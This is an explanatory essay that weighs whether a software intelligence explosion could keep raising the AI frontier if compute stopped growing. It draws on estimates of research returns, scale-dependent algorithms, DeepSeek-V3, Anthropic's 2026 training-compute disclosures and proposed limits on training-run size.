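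## Could software alone keep raising the frontier if computing power stopped growing?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates without any more computing hardware. The systems find better algorithms and data, use them to become more capable or more numerous, and then find further improvements. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts. Some expect several years of progress in one year, while others expect an obstacle to stop the feedback. One possible obstacle is that past efficiency gains may have depended on growing compute.

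### How forecasts use efficiency doublings

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), among others, judge the strength of the feedback by a number called r. Davidson defines it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, twice as much research makes software four times as efficient.

In the simplest version of the model, hardware is fixed and AI systems do all the research, so research effort per month rises in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative research then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and r = 1.5, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months, so progress accelerates. If r = 0.7 instead, they take about 15 and 18 months, so progress slows. Anson Ho of Epoch AI says published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

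Researchers commonly estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Ho now thinks software progress is closer to tenfold a year than to the threefold that earlier estimates of r assumed. With the same research inputs, that change would roughly double r (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1).

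Forecasters also have to estimate how much research ability an efficiency gain would add. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold efficiency gain might give 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. On that estimate, a company that started with 30,000 expert-level systems working at 30 times human speed would end up with 30 million superhuman systems working at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call their model extremely basic and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

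Running more copies of a model and making those copies more capable require different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is enough to run more copies, because a company only needs to run models of the same ability with less computing power. To make the copies more capable, it needs methods that work in its largest training runs. Research effort could therefore keep growing for a while even if the frontier did not rise, but the frontier would rise only if that effort produced such methods.

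### What a freeze could take away

Growing compute has made some existing methods more valuable. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts, which might save a factor of 1.1 in small runs and a factor of 4 in runs of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company adopts the method in small runs, then makes its runs a thousand times larger and measures a fourfold gain. With fixed compute, it would have gained only a factor of 1.1. A forecaster who uses the fourfold figure to estimate r attributes part of the benefit of bigger runs to research.

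The historical estimate in Forethought's notes suggests that the effect could be large. When compute is held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 8. If research inputs were the same, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.74, and the forecast would change from accelerating to slowing progress.

However, the level at which compute stops growing matters as much as the freeze itself. If leading developers had used 10^23 FLOP for every large run since 2017 and made the same inventions in the same years, they would have had roughly the whole 21,400-fold gain by 2025, because the gain at 10^23 FLOP doesn't depend on the size of earlier runs. Most of it would have come at once, with the switch to the Transformer. A freeze today would leave the gains already made at the current scale intact, but old inventions would stop adding more each year, so all further progress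 would have to come from new ones.

A freeze in computing power could also make new inventions harder to find if, as Josephson argues, the most important ones show their value only in large training runs. Josephson estimates that these compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains. That seems too high. Even if they gave a 50-fold gain, they would account for only 76% of the total on a logarithmic scale, assuming the other improvements gave the 3.5-fold gain measured in small models.

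A method whose advantage grows with scale can still be easy to notice in small experiments. In Gundlach's experiments, the Transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP. The correction to Kaplan's scaling rule fits Josephson's argument better, because it would have improved efficiency very little near 10^19 FLOP. AI researchers with small experiment budgets would probably find another improvement like the Transformer more easily than another like that correction.

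Davidson had already raised two objections to this argument. Researchers might be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments, and algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments worldwide now come close to frontier scale. Josephson considers this a fair point but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. A hundred of them, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform about 10^23 FLOP in a month. That is a thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run, but over 2,000 times the compute of all the experiments in the original Transformer paper.

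Both could be right, in which case the effect of a freeze would depend on whether companies could still run these mid-sized experiments. A freeze might even make the experiments more useful. While the largest runs grow fourfold a year, an experiment at a tenth of frontier scale is only a fortieth of the new frontier scale a year later. If the largest runs stopped growing, the experiment would stay equally relevant, and companies could gradually test more ideas at full scale.

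Forethought gives another reason to expect slower progress. With more compute, methods that didn't work before may start to work. Scale-dependent methods also become easier to recognize, because their advantage over a well-tuned older method grows. If compute stayed fixed, researchers would have to keep searching among the methods that work at the current scale, and might run out of good ones.

But Forethought also notes that the past is a poor guide to the future under this picture, which could raise the estimated chance of an explosion. For example, if compute first grew to 10^32 FLOP and then stopped, researchers might find many methods that had been unavailable at 10^27. This possibility is a good reason to be less certain about any forecast based on past rates, but it isn't evidence that such methods exist. There is also less reason to expect many new methods if compute froze at today's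 scale, which researchers have already begun to explore.

Ho considers an explosion less likely after accounting for scale-dependence, but still possible. AI researchers could get around the bottleneck by finding methods that scale much better than current ones, or many smaller improvements that work at any scale. Ho suspects both are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. Better data may be a more promising route, because developers might be able to create better training tasks without larger runs. Ho puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at around 15%, which would require efficiency to double about every three weeks.

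### Davidson's reply

On 26 November 2026, Davidson accepted that scale-dependence weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion but argued that the effect is probably small. The effect depends on how much compute grows between when researchers discover a method and when they measure its gain. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow.

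The table reworks Davidson's example, whose numbers are all illustrative. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25.

| How the company tests its 2026 methods | Compute used by the 2026 methods (FLOP) | Compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the scale of the 2026 model | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3 |
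| At the scale of the 2025 model | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 |

The company would naturally report the gain of 3.3, because it has already trained the 2026 model and only needs to extend the 2025 scaling curve a little. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains come from calculations like this. But a company with frozen compute could use its new methods only at the old scale, so the gain of 2.5 is the right one for estimating r.

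On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is 76% of the larger one, so r falls by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 1.14, still above the threshold of 1, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.91. Many estimates of r are close to 1, so even a modest correction can change the forecast.

The example also assumes fairly strong scale-dependence. If both sets of methods follow power laws, these numbers imply that the scaling exponent rose by 26% in one year. The Transformer's measured exponent was 39% larger than the LSTM's, and most later changes to the network barely affected the exponent. It probably rises by less than 26% in a typical year, which supports Davidson's view that the correction is small.

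More frequent comparisons would reduce the correction further. In the yearly comparison, growth in compute makes the measured gain a third too large (3.3 instead of 2.5). If the same improvement came in four equal steps and the company measured each one, the year's total would be only about 7% too large.

This is a good reason to trust recent company measurements more than long historical ones. Public estimates benefit less because they often compare methods developed many years apart, and compute grew enormously in between. The correction also covers only growth after a discovery. If the company found its 2026 methods through experiments that needed more compute than it had in 2025, testing those methods at the 2025 scale would still give a gain of 2.5, even though a company with frozen compute might never have found them. Frequent measurement therefore does much more to correct inflated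 gains than to show whether the discoveries depended on growing compute.

Davidson asks AI companies to publish data that would show how much scale-dependence matters. For the calculation in the table, a company would have to report how well its new methods perform with the previous year's compute, and how the old methods' performance rises with compute. Repeating the comparison every few months would show whether r stays above 1. Outsiders would also need to know how large the experiments behind each new method were to judge whether a freeze would slow discovery.

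Companies have begun to publish related figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its compute, how much AI research its AI systems perform and how well people oversee AI agents. None of these measurements compares old and new training methods at equal compute. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with James Tillman, Davidson argues more broadly that companies should release the data they hold on these questions.

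### Research with a fixed amount of compute

A real freeze would limit experiments as well as training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes research labour ten times as productive and compute stays fixed, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. It becomes ten times as fast only if research compute also grows tenfold.

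This makes an explosion harder to achieve. If research effort in the earlier model combines labour and compute in this way, and r measures the returns to that combined effort, then with compute frozen, r would have to exceed about 1.8 (1/0.55) for progress to keep accelerating. The exponents are assumptions, and better researchers might need fewer experiments because they choose them better. But a forecast that counts only AI labour leaves out compute, which wouldn't grow.

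According to Tadepalli, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in the company's research over the past year. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand research compute as its researchers became more productive. Allowing for that expansion reduces AI's share to less than half.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the same findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner and as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. The second conclusion requires the feedback to strengthen while compute stays fixed, but Anthropic's compute wasn't fixed. Outsiders also can't check the estimate well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors.

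### DeepSeek-V3

Josephson uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, to ask whether capabilities can advance when computing power is fixed. Export controls had limited DeepSeek's access to the most advanced chips. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 11 times as many, 30.84 million, on more powerful H100s. Josephson attributes the difference to mixture-of-experts, a form of attention that uses less memory, and lower numerical precision in parts of the calculation.

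DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a company with limited hardware can save a lot of compute. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, because it is being compared with a model another company had already trained. Some of the saving is also in time rather than in the number of operations, since chips perform low-precision operations faster. KataGo is more useful for forecasting, because its 2020 run set a record among public Go programs with a quarter of the compute ELF OpenGo had used.

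DeepSeek-V3's training run was also large enough for scale-dependent methods to work well. It took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, if each chip performed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Josephson notes that the model's most important innovations were scale-dependent. DeepSeek could use a method such as mixture-of-experts after other researchers had developed it, but a company that leads the field has to make such discoveries itself.

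The chip-hours cover only the final run. They leave out DeepSeek's earlier experiments and any compute other developers spent on models whose output ended up in the training data. Ho suggests that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output, may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months.

DistilBERT, an older model, was trained to imitate a larger model called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Including BERT's own training raises the total to 103%, which is what a developer starting without BERT would have needed.

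### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic's 2026 models are better evidence about the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some used far less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*.

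GPT-4 used more than 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so a Claude model below the 10^26 line used less than ten times as much. By the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ten times more compute would close only about 37% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A model that advanced the frontier in 2026 presumably scored higher than GPT-5, so better methods and data probably account for most of its advantage over GPT-4. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan also attributes the low training compute to rapid algorithmic progress.

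This is strong evidence that the frontier can rise a long way while the largest training runs grow slowly, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if all compute stopped growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a fourfold increase in Anthropic's compute spending, and the company can use the extra compute for many things besides each model's final training run.

Experiments can easily use as much compute as the final run. For example, a hundred test runs of 10^24 FLOP use 10^26 FLOP in total. Producing training data also takes compute. A language model uses roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 500 billion active parameters would use 10^25 FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens. Developers also use compute to run the finished models, some of which do research or write long answers to difficult questions.

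Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos 5, a bigger model. If so, counting only the compute used to train Opus 4.8 would leave out much of the compute behind its abilities. Nesov also notes that McCandlish's statement covers only "most" of the models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The statement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic could have reached its highest level of capability without larger runs.

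McCandlish similarly distinguishes the size of training runs from the total supply of compute. McCandlish expects that progress could speed up even without much larger runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms, but still considers compute essential to that research.

With total compute frozen, Anthropic could still shift compute between uses. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute of an early reasoning model, so developers had plenty of room to expand it. They could also move compute from serving customers to research. Such shifts can raise the frontier for a time, and outsiders might mistake the temporary gain for a permanent speedup in software progress. Once a company has moved most of the compute it can spare, further gains have to come from better methods.

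### Limits on training runs

Some proposed international agreements would impose a partial freeze by limiting the size of training runs. Forethought discusses one with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters also want to restrict research on algorithms, because they expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. If efficiency doubled every 8 months, a run at the limit would match an older run of 10^26 FLOP after about four and a half years. If it doubled every 13 months, that would take just over seven years. The 13-month figure comes from estimates at 10^18 FLOP, so it only illustrates how much the assumed rate matters.

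Forethought concludes that limits on run size would work better than earlier estimates suggested, and that restrictions on research would be less necessary. The opposite holds if compute keeps growing. One proposal, AI 2040, would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this would work, because larger runs would make scale-dependent methods easier to find and make new ones possible.

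Anthropic's disclosure complicates such limits. backslashN worries that if frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, developers could soon train dangerous models on computers that nobody monitors. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

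IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers' models start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. McCandlish argues that the higher threshold can miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Limits on pretraining have a similar weakness. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warns that developers might respond to such limits by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can raise capability without lowering pretraining loss.
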